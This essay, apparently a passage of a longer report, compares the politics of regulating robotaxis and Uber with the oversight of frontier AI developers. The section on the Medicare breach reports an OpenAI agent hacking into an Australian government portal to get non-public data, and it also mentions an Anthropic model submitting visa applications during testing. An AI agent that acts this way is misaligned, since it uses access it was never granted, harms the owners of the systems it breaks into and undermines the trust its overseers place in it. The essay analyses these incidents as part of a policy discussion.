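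California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and made the order public six days later. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the freeways. The DMV gave no date for a decision.

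Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It had already stopped freeway service in May that year, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. In response to the November order, Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the episodes were "largely isolated". It continued to offer rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

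The DMV acted less than a week after these incidents, whereas San Francisco had been asking the state for tighter conditions since January 2023. The DMV may have moved faster because the cars had now obstructed the state's own highway patrol, which would suggest that regulators respond faster when a problem affects their own government. But the comparison is weak evidence for this, because mistakes at freeway speeds are also more dangerous, and the DMV gained the power to impose partial restrictions only in April 2026.

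San Francisco and Waymo were cooperating again less than a week after the order became public. Flooding had caused traffic backups involving Waymos the week before, and more heavy rain was expected. Lurie announced on 22 November that Waymo had agreed to pause its service in the city (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. the next day with no end date, and Lurie said the city appreciated the decision (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

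This was a much bigger concession than the few hours a day that Austin's school district had requested unsuccessfully. Waymo may have learned from the complaints in San Francisco. It may also have wanted to avoid another public failure while the DMV was reviewing its freeway permit, or simply to keep its cars out of the water.

### How well costs explain the changes

Following one company in one city over time is a useful test because it largely removes differences between companies and places. Waymo ran the cars throughout, and San Francisco never had the power to refuse them a permit. Those constants can't explain why the fire department was hostile in 2023 and friendly in 2024, or why the mayor promoted Waymo in 2025 and asked for tougher rules in 2026. The problems that firefighters and residents had to put up with changed over this period, and the city's relations with Waymo mostly changed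 with them.

Elections explain only some of the changes in how city officials viewed Waymo. The fire department's view improved before London Breed left office as mayor in January 2025, and Lurie's view worsened while he was mayor. But his election may well explain why city hall was so welcoming in 2025, because he valued Waymo for the economy and the city's image as well as for its effect on traffic.

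Fleet size is harder to separate from cost. A larger fleet can block more streets, but it also takes more business from taxi drivers and wins more riders who might defend the service. The time that cars spend blocking other people depends on three things:

blocked minutes = miles driven × stops per mile × minutes per stop

Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles a month and blocks the street 50 times, for 10 minutes each time, or 500 minutes in total. A few years later it drives 3 million miles a month, blocks the street half as often per mile and clears each stop in 8 minutes. It now makes 75 such stops a month, which block streets for 600 minutes. The fire department can be right that the problem has got worse even though the company's cars and its response have both improved.

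The cost explanation works better if it gives extra weight to failures that are dangerous or that many voters see, because even total blocked time may not be a good measure of what angers officials. In July 2026 Elias said the fire department had 31 internal documents about robotaxi incidents, which a deputy chief used in meetings with the companies. Those incidents had not turned Lurie against Waymo, but one very public evening of gridlock helped turn him. Blocking an ambulance for ten minutes may also matter more than blocking an empty side street for an hour.

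California's new quarterly reports on mileage and stalled cars should help to separate these explanations. From July 2028 companies will also have to report response times. Researchers could compare those figures with complaints from the fire department and from elected officials:

- If costs matter most, complaints should follow blocked minutes, especially minutes in front of emergency vehicles.
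- If people mainly object to the number of robotaxis, complaints should rise with miles driven even when the cars rarely block anybody.
- If politicians matter most, city hall's position should change after elections while firefighters' complaints stay much the same.

Los Angeles would be a useful comparison because it has the same state rules and a different mayor. Chan's fee, which would pay the city for delays, could provide another test. If San Francisco adopts it and the delays stay as long and as frequent, fewer complaints from firefighters would mean that the lack of payment was a large part of their grievance. If they complain just as much, they were probably more worried about reaching people too late.

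## Who gains, who loses and who is compensated

A fee for blocking fire engines would not compensate a driver who loses fares to robotaxis. New transport services take income from people who already carry passengers. When Uber arrived, those people were taxi drivers and owners, and now they include Uber and Lyft drivers. A political explanation for conflict is that a small group facing large losses will organise, while the many people who would each gain a little will not, and elected officials then respond to the group that organised.

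### Why the smaller loss can win

Suppose that 500,000 people in a city each take 20 robotaxi trips a year and save $4 a trip. Each saves $80 a year, and together they save $40 million. The service displaces 2,500 full-time drivers, who each earn $12,000 a year less in their next-best job, so together they lose $30 million a year. The city's residents are $10 million a year better off overall. But if attending a council hearing costs $100 in time and lost pay, a driver may well think it worth going, while no rider will.

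A driver could also stay at home and let other drivers attend the hearings. Unions and trade associations matter because they solve this problem by collecting dues and paying somebody to attend every hearing. Riders have no such body, but the company has more to gain than anyone and can organise them, as Uber did with its petitions.

The riders in this example outnumber the drivers by 200 to one, so if even 1% of them voted on the issue, they would outvote the drivers two to one. A mayor who expects a close race might therefore be more careful about angering riders. But a close race also makes the drivers' 2,500 reliable votes more valuable, so we can't tell from the theory alone which group benefits from political competition.

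### Bans on Uber in 174 American cities

Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, argued that political competition helps riders. They expected mayors who were hard to remove to side with taxi companies, because a long-serving mayor has had years to build a relationship with those companies and has less to fear from everyone else.

Paik and colleagues studied UberX, the low-cost service whose drivers use their own cars, in 174 US cities that it entered between 2011 and 2015. Of these, 62 (36%) banned it soon after it arrived. The researchers counted a city as having a ban if it sent cease-and-desist letters, fined or arrested drivers, sued, or wrote rules so similar to the taxi rules that Uber or Lyft left. A city counted even if only one of the companies left. Two of the researchers and an assistant independently coded the cities from 8,183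 news articles, and their agreement was high.

To measure political competition, they counted how many terms the mayor had won by the time Uber arrived. The average was two. They then estimated a logit model, which relates the odds of a ban to several characteristics of a city at once. The odds are the chance of a ban divided by the chance of no ban. The model for the number of terms *t* has the form

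log(odds of a ban) = 0.40*t* + other characteristics

The other characteristics include population, unemployment, crime, the size of the taxi industry, the mayor's age and race, and how early Uber entered the city. Complete data existed for 149 cities. The coefficient of 0.40 means each extra term multiplied the odds of a ban by about 1.5. The p-value was 0.011, so a coefficient this far from zero would be unlikely if terms served made no difference. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of about 1.1 to 2.

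In a city with average characteristics, another term raised the chance of a ban by a modest 4.4 percentage points, so most of the variation among cities must come from something else.

The selection problem affects these results less than most evidence about robotaxis, because Uber went almost everywhere and entered 90% of its markets within two years. One of its regional managers told Paik and colleagues in December 2014 that the company ignored the political strength of local taxi companies because it expected hostility everywhere. No city in the data held a mayoral election between Uber's arrival and the city's first response, so the fight over Uber can't have decided who was mayor when the city responded.

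### Small cities, jobs and taxi companies

The mayor's tenure seemed to matter less in larger cities and in cities with high unemployment. With a mayor in a fourth term, the model predicts these chances of a ban:

| Type of city | Chance of a ban |
|---|---|
| Smaller population | 46% |
| Larger population | 11% |
| Low unemployment | 45% |
| High unemployment | 18% |

Paik and colleagues suggest that a large city is more likely to have a consumer group, an expert or a newspaper that will challenge the taxi companies' account. Where unemployment is high, a mayor has a reason to welcome a company that offers driving jobs. The statistical evidence on city size and unemployment is weaker than for the main result, with p-values of 0.053 and 0.051.

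The "larger" cities are those above the median population, which was only about 145,000. In the model, once a mayor in these cities has served four terms, another term has almost no effect. The study may therefore explain Uber's reception in small cities better than in San Francisco or Austin.

The result for unemployment should reverse for robotaxis. Uber offered work to people without jobs, which gave mayors worried about unemployment a reason to admit it in 2014. Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so mayors with the same worry now have a reason to keep them out.

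The figures on taxi companies more directly support the idea that small groups organise better. Bans were more likely where the average taxi company had higher revenue. With that held constant, they were less likely where the taxi industry had higher total revenue. If two cities' taxi industries earn the same total, but one has two companies and the other has 20, the model predicts a higher chance of a ban in the city with two. This makes sense if two owners can agree on a lobbyist more easily than 20 can. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the two revenue measures overlap a good deal and the simple correlation between total revenue and bans is positive.

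Paik and colleagues also tested whether bans were less common where Uber undercut taxi fares by more. The estimate was consistent with this but too uncertain to be more than weak evidence.

### What terms in office measure

Tenure was not random, so Paik and colleagues ran a second test, in which they counted mayors who had won at least three terms as long-serving. They estimated how likely each city was to have a long-serving mayor, given its other characteristics. They compared each city that had one with a weighted average of cities that didn't, giving the most weight to those with similar estimates. Long-serving mayors were associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of a ban. The confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 40, so the effect could be trivial or very large.

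Matching removes only the differences that researchers have measured. For example, some voters may dislike change, so they would re-elect the same mayor and also prefer the taxis they know. A ban would then reflect what the public wanted.

The number of terms a mayor has served is also a rough measure of electoral competition. A mayor who has won five elections with 51% of the vote faces more competition than a newcomer who ran unopposed, but counting terms ranks the newcomer as facing more. A mayor may also stay in office because voters think the city is well run. Paik and colleagues got similar results using years in office, which has the same weakness. Winning margins would have been a useful check.

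If taxi companies benefit from a relationship with the mayor, tenure should matter most where mayors have the most power. When Paik and colleagues added the form of city government to their model, their results changed little. But they did not report whether tenure had a larger effect under strong mayors, which would have tested the mechanism more directly.

The study covers only each city's first response. Some bans were temporary, and several states soon overrode their cities. A secure mayor and a well-connected taxi company could keep Uber out for a while, but that didn't determine the city's later relationship with Uber.

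### Riders, taxpayers and national taxi associations

Taxi companies opposed Uber in most places, so their opposition alone can't explain why some governments gave way. Thelen's *Regulating Uber* looks at what each country argued about and who joined the argument as a result. Thelen coded 631 newspaper articles published up to June 2016: 358 from the United States, 184 from Germany and 89 from Sweden. The table shows the three actors the articles mentioned most often.

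| Country | Share of articles mentioning each actor |
|---|---|
| United States | City governments 28%, taxi industry 23%, unions 15% |
| Germany | Taxi industry 58%, city governments 11%, national government 11% |
| Sweden | National government 36%, tax authorities 28%, taxi industry 20% |

In the United States, Uber fought one city at a time. It presented each dispute as a choice between innovation and a taxi monopoly, and rallied its riders, as in Portland. Disputes over drivers' rights mostly went to the courts, where they moved slowly while Uber kept growing.

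German taxi companies had national associations, which let them respond everywhere at once. Uber launched its low-cost service in Berlin in April 2014. By September a court had issued a nationwide injunction, and a general ruling followed in March 2015. The early legal action also made it hard for Uber to recruit drivers. Customers waited a long time for cars, so the company never built the large, loyal ridership that had helped it in American cities.

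Sweden had removed its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990, so Uber met less resistance at first. The head of marketing at Stockholm's oldest taxi company welcomed it. Conflict later arose over tax. Passengers' payments went to Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands, which passed 80% on to the drivers, and the Swedish tax agency had no record of the transfers. Taxi companies complained that Uber's drivers could undercut them by evading tax. Unions joined them because taxes pay for most Swedish social benefits. In 2016, Uber ended its low-cost service with unlicensed drivers but kept its service with licensed drivers.

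The same residents can therefore support a company as riders and oppose it as taxpayers. This qualifies the claim about small groups. The Swedish taxi companies did not have to defeat the wider public, because the public shared their complaint.

A comparison of three countries can't establish the cause, since they differ in many other ways. Newspapers are also better evidence of how people argued than of why governments acted. But Thelen makes a good case against one obvious alternative explanation, that Uber did better where taxi rules were already loose. Germany and most large American cities both regulated taxis heavily, but Uber fared very differently in Germany than in those cities.

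A ride-hailing company can organize its riders into a lobby, as Uber did in New York City. When Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the number of Uber cars, the company added a "DeBlasio" tab to its app through which riders could object. Thousands signed petitions and emailed council members, which Paik and colleagues think arguably tipped the outcome. In *The politics of platform capitalism*, Seidl (2022) mapped which actors made which arguments in the city's fights over Uber. He concluded that the success of regulation depends on whether its supporters can build a broad coalition, and that the story they tell affects who joins.

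A company that loses a fight over a city's rules doesn't always leave or give in. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, compared New York, Madrid and Berlin and found that Uber often adapted to local rules while continuing to challenge them, which Valdez calls "contentious compliance".

### Massachusetts drops its permit

Taxi companies once wanted to keep ride-hailing drivers out as newcomers. In Massachusetts, these drivers are now an organised group with something to defend. They voted to form a union in May 2026, according to *‘This affects our income’* (Adame, 2026). The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 people.

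That spring, Governor Maura Healey's administration was preparing the Mass Wins Act, a bill to attract investment, and originally planned to use it to legalise driverless ride services. The state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, met labour leaders, including some from the drivers' union, and the administration dropped the provision. Wilkins (2026) gives this account in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, based on Boston Globe reporting.

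The sequence of events fits the political explanation well. Mark Fagan, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". Paley's statement was vaguer and mentioned hearing from employers and communities as well as labour. The administration may have had other doubts about the language, but the meeting makes it hard to believe that the drivers were irrelevant.

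The dispute continued after the language was dropped. In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge, and several groups testified about the economic and safety risks (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026). A month later, a group led by former state transport secretary Jamey Tesler urged the state to set up oversight before driverless cars became widespread, with the state transport department taking the lead (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts*, 2026).

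Illinois may be heading the same way. Its legislators were considering a pilot programme in November while Waymo's cars mapped Chicago, but the bill had stalled and ride-hailing drivers were warning of job losses (Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

### Minneapolis and the safety monitor

Supporters of drivers in Minneapolis had a harder task, because they needed to pass a new rule. Waymo had been testing there since the previous winter with people behind the wheel. In the spring, Minnesota legislators from both parties agreed that the state needed rules for driverless cars, but they disagreed about safety and economic effects, and no bill passed. It was unclear whether cities had the legal authority to act instead.

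The Minneapolis City Council tried to require a human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car from October 2027. The monitor would need a driving licence, and the company would have to pay them at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Supporters argued that thousands of drivers could otherwise lose their work. Waymo said the ordinance went too far and would limit its ability to operate.

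The council approved the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). On 15 October the council tried to override the veto but fell short of the nine votes it needed. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reported that seven members voted for the override and five against.

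Before the vote, a spokesperson said Mayor Frey saw the ordinance as a "back door ban" that would tempt the state to override the city, according to MPR News. Frey wanted the state to regulate instead. He could thus use the possibility of preemption to argue against a strict local rule before any state law existed.

The drivers' allies may have been about as strong in Minneapolis as in Massachusetts. But in Minneapolis they had to make a change and then find a two-thirds majority to defend it, while in Massachusetts they only had to stop one. If robotaxis had instead needed the Minneapolis council's approval, the same seven members could have refused it, since they are a majority of the 13-member council. Whether a service is legal by default can therefore matter as much as how well its opponents organise.

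Some of the drivers' opponents also have a lot to gain. Supporters of driverless cars in Minnesota argue that the cars would prevent drivers from discriminating against disabled passengers. A blind person who is often refused rides because of a guide dog gains far more than $4 a trip, and disability groups already know how to organise.

Since the veto, Minneapolis council member Robin Wonsley has promised another attempt to regulate robotaxis. In the same week, neighbouring St. Paul told its planning commission to study the subject and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protection, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

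### Paying the people who lose

If drivers oppose a service because it lowers their income, paying them might end their opposition. In the invented city at the start, a charge of $3 on each of the 10 million trips would raise $30 million. That would cover the drivers' whole loss and still leave riders $1 a trip better off.

The Minneapolis ordinance can be seen as compensation in the form of jobs, but it would be expensive. Suppose each robotaxi in the invented city makes two trips an hour, and a monitor costs $17 an hour. The 10 million trips take 5 million hours, so the monitors cost $85 million a year, almost three times what the drivers stood to lose. This adds $8.50 to the cost of a trip on which the rider was saving $4. The service would probably not survive, which is roughly what Frey meant by a back-door ban. A monitor might also make the cars safer or help move a stalled one, but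 the city would have to value those benefits very highly to justify the expense.

A tax on robotaxi travel is cheaper, but companies opposed a mileage tax, among other terms, in Washington, D.C.'s bill to allow driverless services. The bill has not yet opened the city to those services, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether such a tax reduces conflict.

Governments have also offered people who stood to lose something other than money:

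| Place | What the government or company offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | A right for ride-hailing drivers to unionise | The council approved it 9–0, and opponents tied it up in court |
| New York City | A drivers' association that could give Uber its views, but was explicitly not a union | Uber agreed to it |
| Sweden | Tax and licensing rules that put Uber on a more equal footing with taxis | Uber kept its licensed service, and the government planned a new law for app-based taxis |

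These examples come from *Regulating Uber*. Sweden's approach seems to have reduced the conflict most, perhaps because it addressed the complaint that united the coalition. Seattle's law gave drivers more power but moved the fight to the courts. The New York association required little of Uber, which is probably why Uber accepted it and why it could not settle much.

Compensation is harder when the losses are very large. The price of a New York taxi medallion, the permit to operate a yellow cab, fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 two years later. A charge of $1 a trip would have needed more than a million trips to cover the loss on one medallion. Owners therefore had strong reason to fight, and a small surcharge could not have bought their consent. Ride-hailing drivers have less money invested in their work, so a robotaxi company could compensate them more cheaply.

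Drivers must also believe the payments will continue. Suppose a driver will lose $12,000 a year for five years, and the state promises to replace all of it. If the first payment is certain but there is a 20% chance each year that legislators end the scheme, the promised $60,000 is worth about $40,000 on average. A cautious driver would keep opposing the service or ask for more of the money at the start.

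A union makes a bargain easier to reach because it can negotiate for all drivers and hold the other side to the terms. It also makes opposition more effective, so a company may prefer to deal with drivers who have no union. Companies in Massachusetts no longer have that choice. Drivers there have the most bargaining power before driverless services become legal, because the companies need a legal change that the union has helped block once. After a launch, the companies would have much less reason to compensate them.

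## What carries over to the oversight of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, also bargain with public authorities over permission, information and penalties, so we can try the same explanations on them. But unlike ride-hailing drivers, who know which companies threaten their income and which governor to lobby, someone harmed by frontier AI may not know which model was involved or which government was supposed to oversee it.

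### Who oversees the developers

No US authority licenses frontier models. States require disclosure, government institutes test models by agreement, and the EU has the broadest legal powers.

| Authority | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Require published safety plans and incident reports; seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Approve or block a release |
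| New York, under the RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Require similar plans and faster incident reports | Approve or block a release |
| US federal government | Test models that companies choose to submit | Compel companies to submit them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models under voluntary agreements | Compel access or block a release |
| European Commission's AI Office, under the EU AI Act | Demand documents, evaluate models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, restrict a model in the EU | Control a model that nobody offers in the EU |

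Cities and counties are missing because they mostly regulate the buildings where companies train and run the models, through rules on land use and, in some places, air pollution.

### Where the comparison breaks

Firefighters know at once when a robotaxi blocks their engine, but an agency may not notice that an AI agent has broken into its server. The company running the agent may also be on another continent.

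A robotaxi company also enters one city at a time, so Austin's fire department could learn from San Francisco's. An AI developer can release a model to customers in much of the world on the same day. This reduces the selection problem, because the company isn't picking friendly places, but few governments can then learn from an earlier launch elsewhere. Researchers would have to compare how one company behaves under different laws, such as how quickly it reports similar incidents to California and to the EU.

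Lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle in overseeing frontier AI than in local regulation. A transport department can count stalled cars, but judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. The company controls the access and employs many of the specialists. A regulator that can't check the company's claims may have to accept them, which has much the same effect as regulatory capture even if every official is determined to be tough.

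The theory of repeated dealings has a weakness here too, because tit-for-tat punishes the first evasion only after it happens. That is tolerable when the offence is blocking a bus lane. Experts disagree about how likely a frontier model is to cause a disaster, but if the first serious failure could kill thousands of people, punishing the company afterwards would be a poor substitute for checks beforehand.

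The comparison holds up best for data centres. They stand in one place, and the neighbours breathe the air.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, started operating a data centre in South Memphis in June 2024. It installed 35 gas turbines there without permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a press release from lawyers who represent the project's opponents. The local regulator was the Shelby County Health Department. The turbines ran under an exemption for equipment that stays less than a year, and local groups disputed it as early as August 2024, in their *Letter from Memphis coalition to SCHD* (2024).

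In July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent turbines. *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) noted that the company had already spent months running dozens of turbines without pollution controls. According to the Tri-State Defender, the permanent turbines would have equipment to cut nitrogen oxides, and the department said xAI had met all applicable rules. State representative Justin Pearson told WREG, a Memphis television station, that the permit sent a message that breaking environmental law in the county was acceptable.

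This resembles Uber's strategy in Portland, except that xAI and the regulator were hardly in conflict. When two civil rights and environmental groups appealed the permit, xAI and the health department both asked for a dismissal, and a local board ended the appeal by a vote of 6–1, according to the Tri-State Defender. The dispute was between residents and both the company and its regulator. The department's position could reflect leniency, capture or an honest reading of an unclear exemption. It did eventually require pollution controls, which counts somewhat against capture.

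Starting early probably did more to get xAI its power sooner than to help it get a permit. The department was willing to defend the permit on appeal, so it might well have granted it to a company that had waited. xAI also chose Memphis, perhaps expecting a helpful regulator. Unlike Uber, it didn't need to win over local users, because a data centre's customers can be anywhere.

xAI did something similar across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, but there it consulted the regulator first. In July 2025 the state's environmental agency told the company that its turbines would be exempt, because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. The company installed them between August and December. Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, reported the following February that turbines were still running in defiance of federal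 rules.

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private groups go to court. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Justice Department tried to take over the case and end it, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*), but the court refused.

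On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state agency had told xAI its view, but ruled that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines did not count as mobile (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). A friendly regulator's assurance therefore gives a company little protection when somebody else can sue.

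The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, which a company in a hurry might consider worth paying. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate year-long violation, the maximum would be over $1.2 billion. The case is undecided, and the turbines had been running for about a year by the time of the ruling.

### The Medicare breach

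In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Documents that the government later released give this sequence in Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

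1. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
3. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
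4. Almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
5. On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real. It took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator to hear about it.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still complained that the company took "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

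OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency. It had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects the public statements. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then answered questions from Australian lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

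American reporting laws might not have helped. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell California about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The main kinds of incident are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or loss of control of a model, if somebody dies or is injured
- harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage
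- a model's deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but its revised text largely follows California's approach to which incidents must be reported. If both laws had covered the breach and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August and to California by 27 August. Neither law would have required it to tell Australia. Austin was in a similar position after Cruise's collision in San Francisco.

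As with robotaxis, a company that cares only about money would compare the cost of reporting with the expected cost of concealment. Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion in almost three months. Suppose there was a 5% chance that it would ever have noticed, and that reporting cost OpenAI $2 million in lawyers and bad publicity. Reporting would then be worthwhile only if getting caught concealing the intrusion cost more than $40 million in fines and lost business.

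Employees can change this calculation. If 20 people inside the company knew about the breach and each had a 3% chance of revealing it, the chance of discovery would rise to about 48%, and a penalty of just over $4 million would be enough. SB 53's whistleblower protections may therefore encourage honest reporting more than its fines do.

OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting a breach that nobody else had found, even though it did so late. It may have worried about leaks, or wanted to stay on good terms with a country that AI companies value as a site for data centres. Many of its staff presumably also thought that telling the victim was right.

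The incident also fits the cost explanation. Services Australia had to investigate and repair a weakness at short notice, with analysts working overnight, because of an experiment it knew nothing about. OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. An agreed emergency contact, like the one fire departments ask robotaxi companies to provide, would have saved both sides days.

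### Testing before release

The nearest equivalent to training firefighters before a robotaxi launch is letting a government institute test a model before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. Such institutes give governments some expertise, so they don't have to rely entirely on companies' own results.

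An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 extended the practice. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order did not give the government authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports.

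Thirty days might be enough to find a way around a model's safeguards and get the company to fix it, but it is probably too short to change how the company trained the model. Austin's firefighters had the same difficulty with Zoox, which had already built its robotaxi without a steering wheel by the time they met the company.

The Medicare breach exposes a more serious gap. It happened during internal training and evaluation, so a test 30 days before release would have come too late. The same is true of an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications while the company was testing it. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), that incident prompted the first action of the White House's new AI task force, which told companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour. Robotaxi companies can also do serious damage before launch, as Uber's test car did in Tempe,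 but a city can see test cars on its streets.

Secrecy is another problem. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates complained that the federal testing framework was confidential and urged the president to publish it. Tesla's undisclosed changes to its Austin launch raised the same objection. There is a case for keeping detailed test results private, since they could help attackers, but it is much harder to see why the rules for testing should be secret.

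No public evidence yet shows that companies with testing agreements behave better towards regulators than they otherwise would. The selection problem also applies here, because a company that expects to do badly can decline to take part.

### Washington and the states

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, much as Texas bars its cities from regulating robotaxis. Section 43201(c) of the original One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have stopped states and their political subdivisions for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate struck out the section by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026).

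Hung gives a local example of what was at stake, an ordinance in Portland, Oregon, that restricts businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Hung objects that the moratorium offered no oversight to replace the laws it displaced. Texas left a similar gap in its oversight of robotaxis for eight years. Hung prefers cooperative federalism, in which the federal government might set minimum standards and leave states room to experiment.

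The threatened moratorium also gave states little reason to moderate their laws because, according to Hung, it would have overridden laws regardless of their aims.

After the Senate vote, the White House tried other methods. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. The order can put pressure on states but can't repeal their laws. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, although in a form closer to California's law than the version the legislature had passed. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to the policy database AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress has not enacted it.

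Federal regulation doesn't have to come with preemption, as three proposals put forward by members of Congress by early December 2026 show. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They have little chance of passing before the current Congress ends in January.

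The dispute over robotaxis suggests that under a moratorium on state AI laws, states would have continued the argument through their attorneys general, members of Congress and the press. This is a guess, because the Senate vote kept the moratorium from taking effect.

### Who pays for the fight

In the fights over Uber, the taxi companies were the small group with a lot to lose, and they wanted strict rules. In frontier AI, that group is the developers and their investors, many of whom want looser rules. Safety laws protect nearly everyone a little, so the political explanation predicts weak laws.

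Some of the evidence fits. Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, campaigns against what it regards as excessive state regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act.

An earlier draft of the June 2026 executive order asked for 90 days of access before release. Trump put off signing it after objections from industry figures, including the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks, and the final order asked for 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Trump said he delayed it because he was concerned that such a policy could dull America's technological edge (Newsday, 2026). Both industry lobbying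 and Trump's own views may have played a part.

But the industry is divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic may believe in the rules, and they may also cost it less than a rival, since it already published safety plans of the kind SB 53 requires. Uber and Lyft sometimes disagreed about tactics, but neither funded the other side.

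The 99–1 vote is harder to explain with the theory, because the companies that wanted the moratorium were rich and well organised. But governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed the moratorium to defend their own powers. A diffuse public interest can win when it coincides with the interests of officials who already have staff, lawyers and a reason to get involved. Similarly, in Sweden, the tax agency and the unions had their own reasons to oppose Uber.

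### Promises with dates

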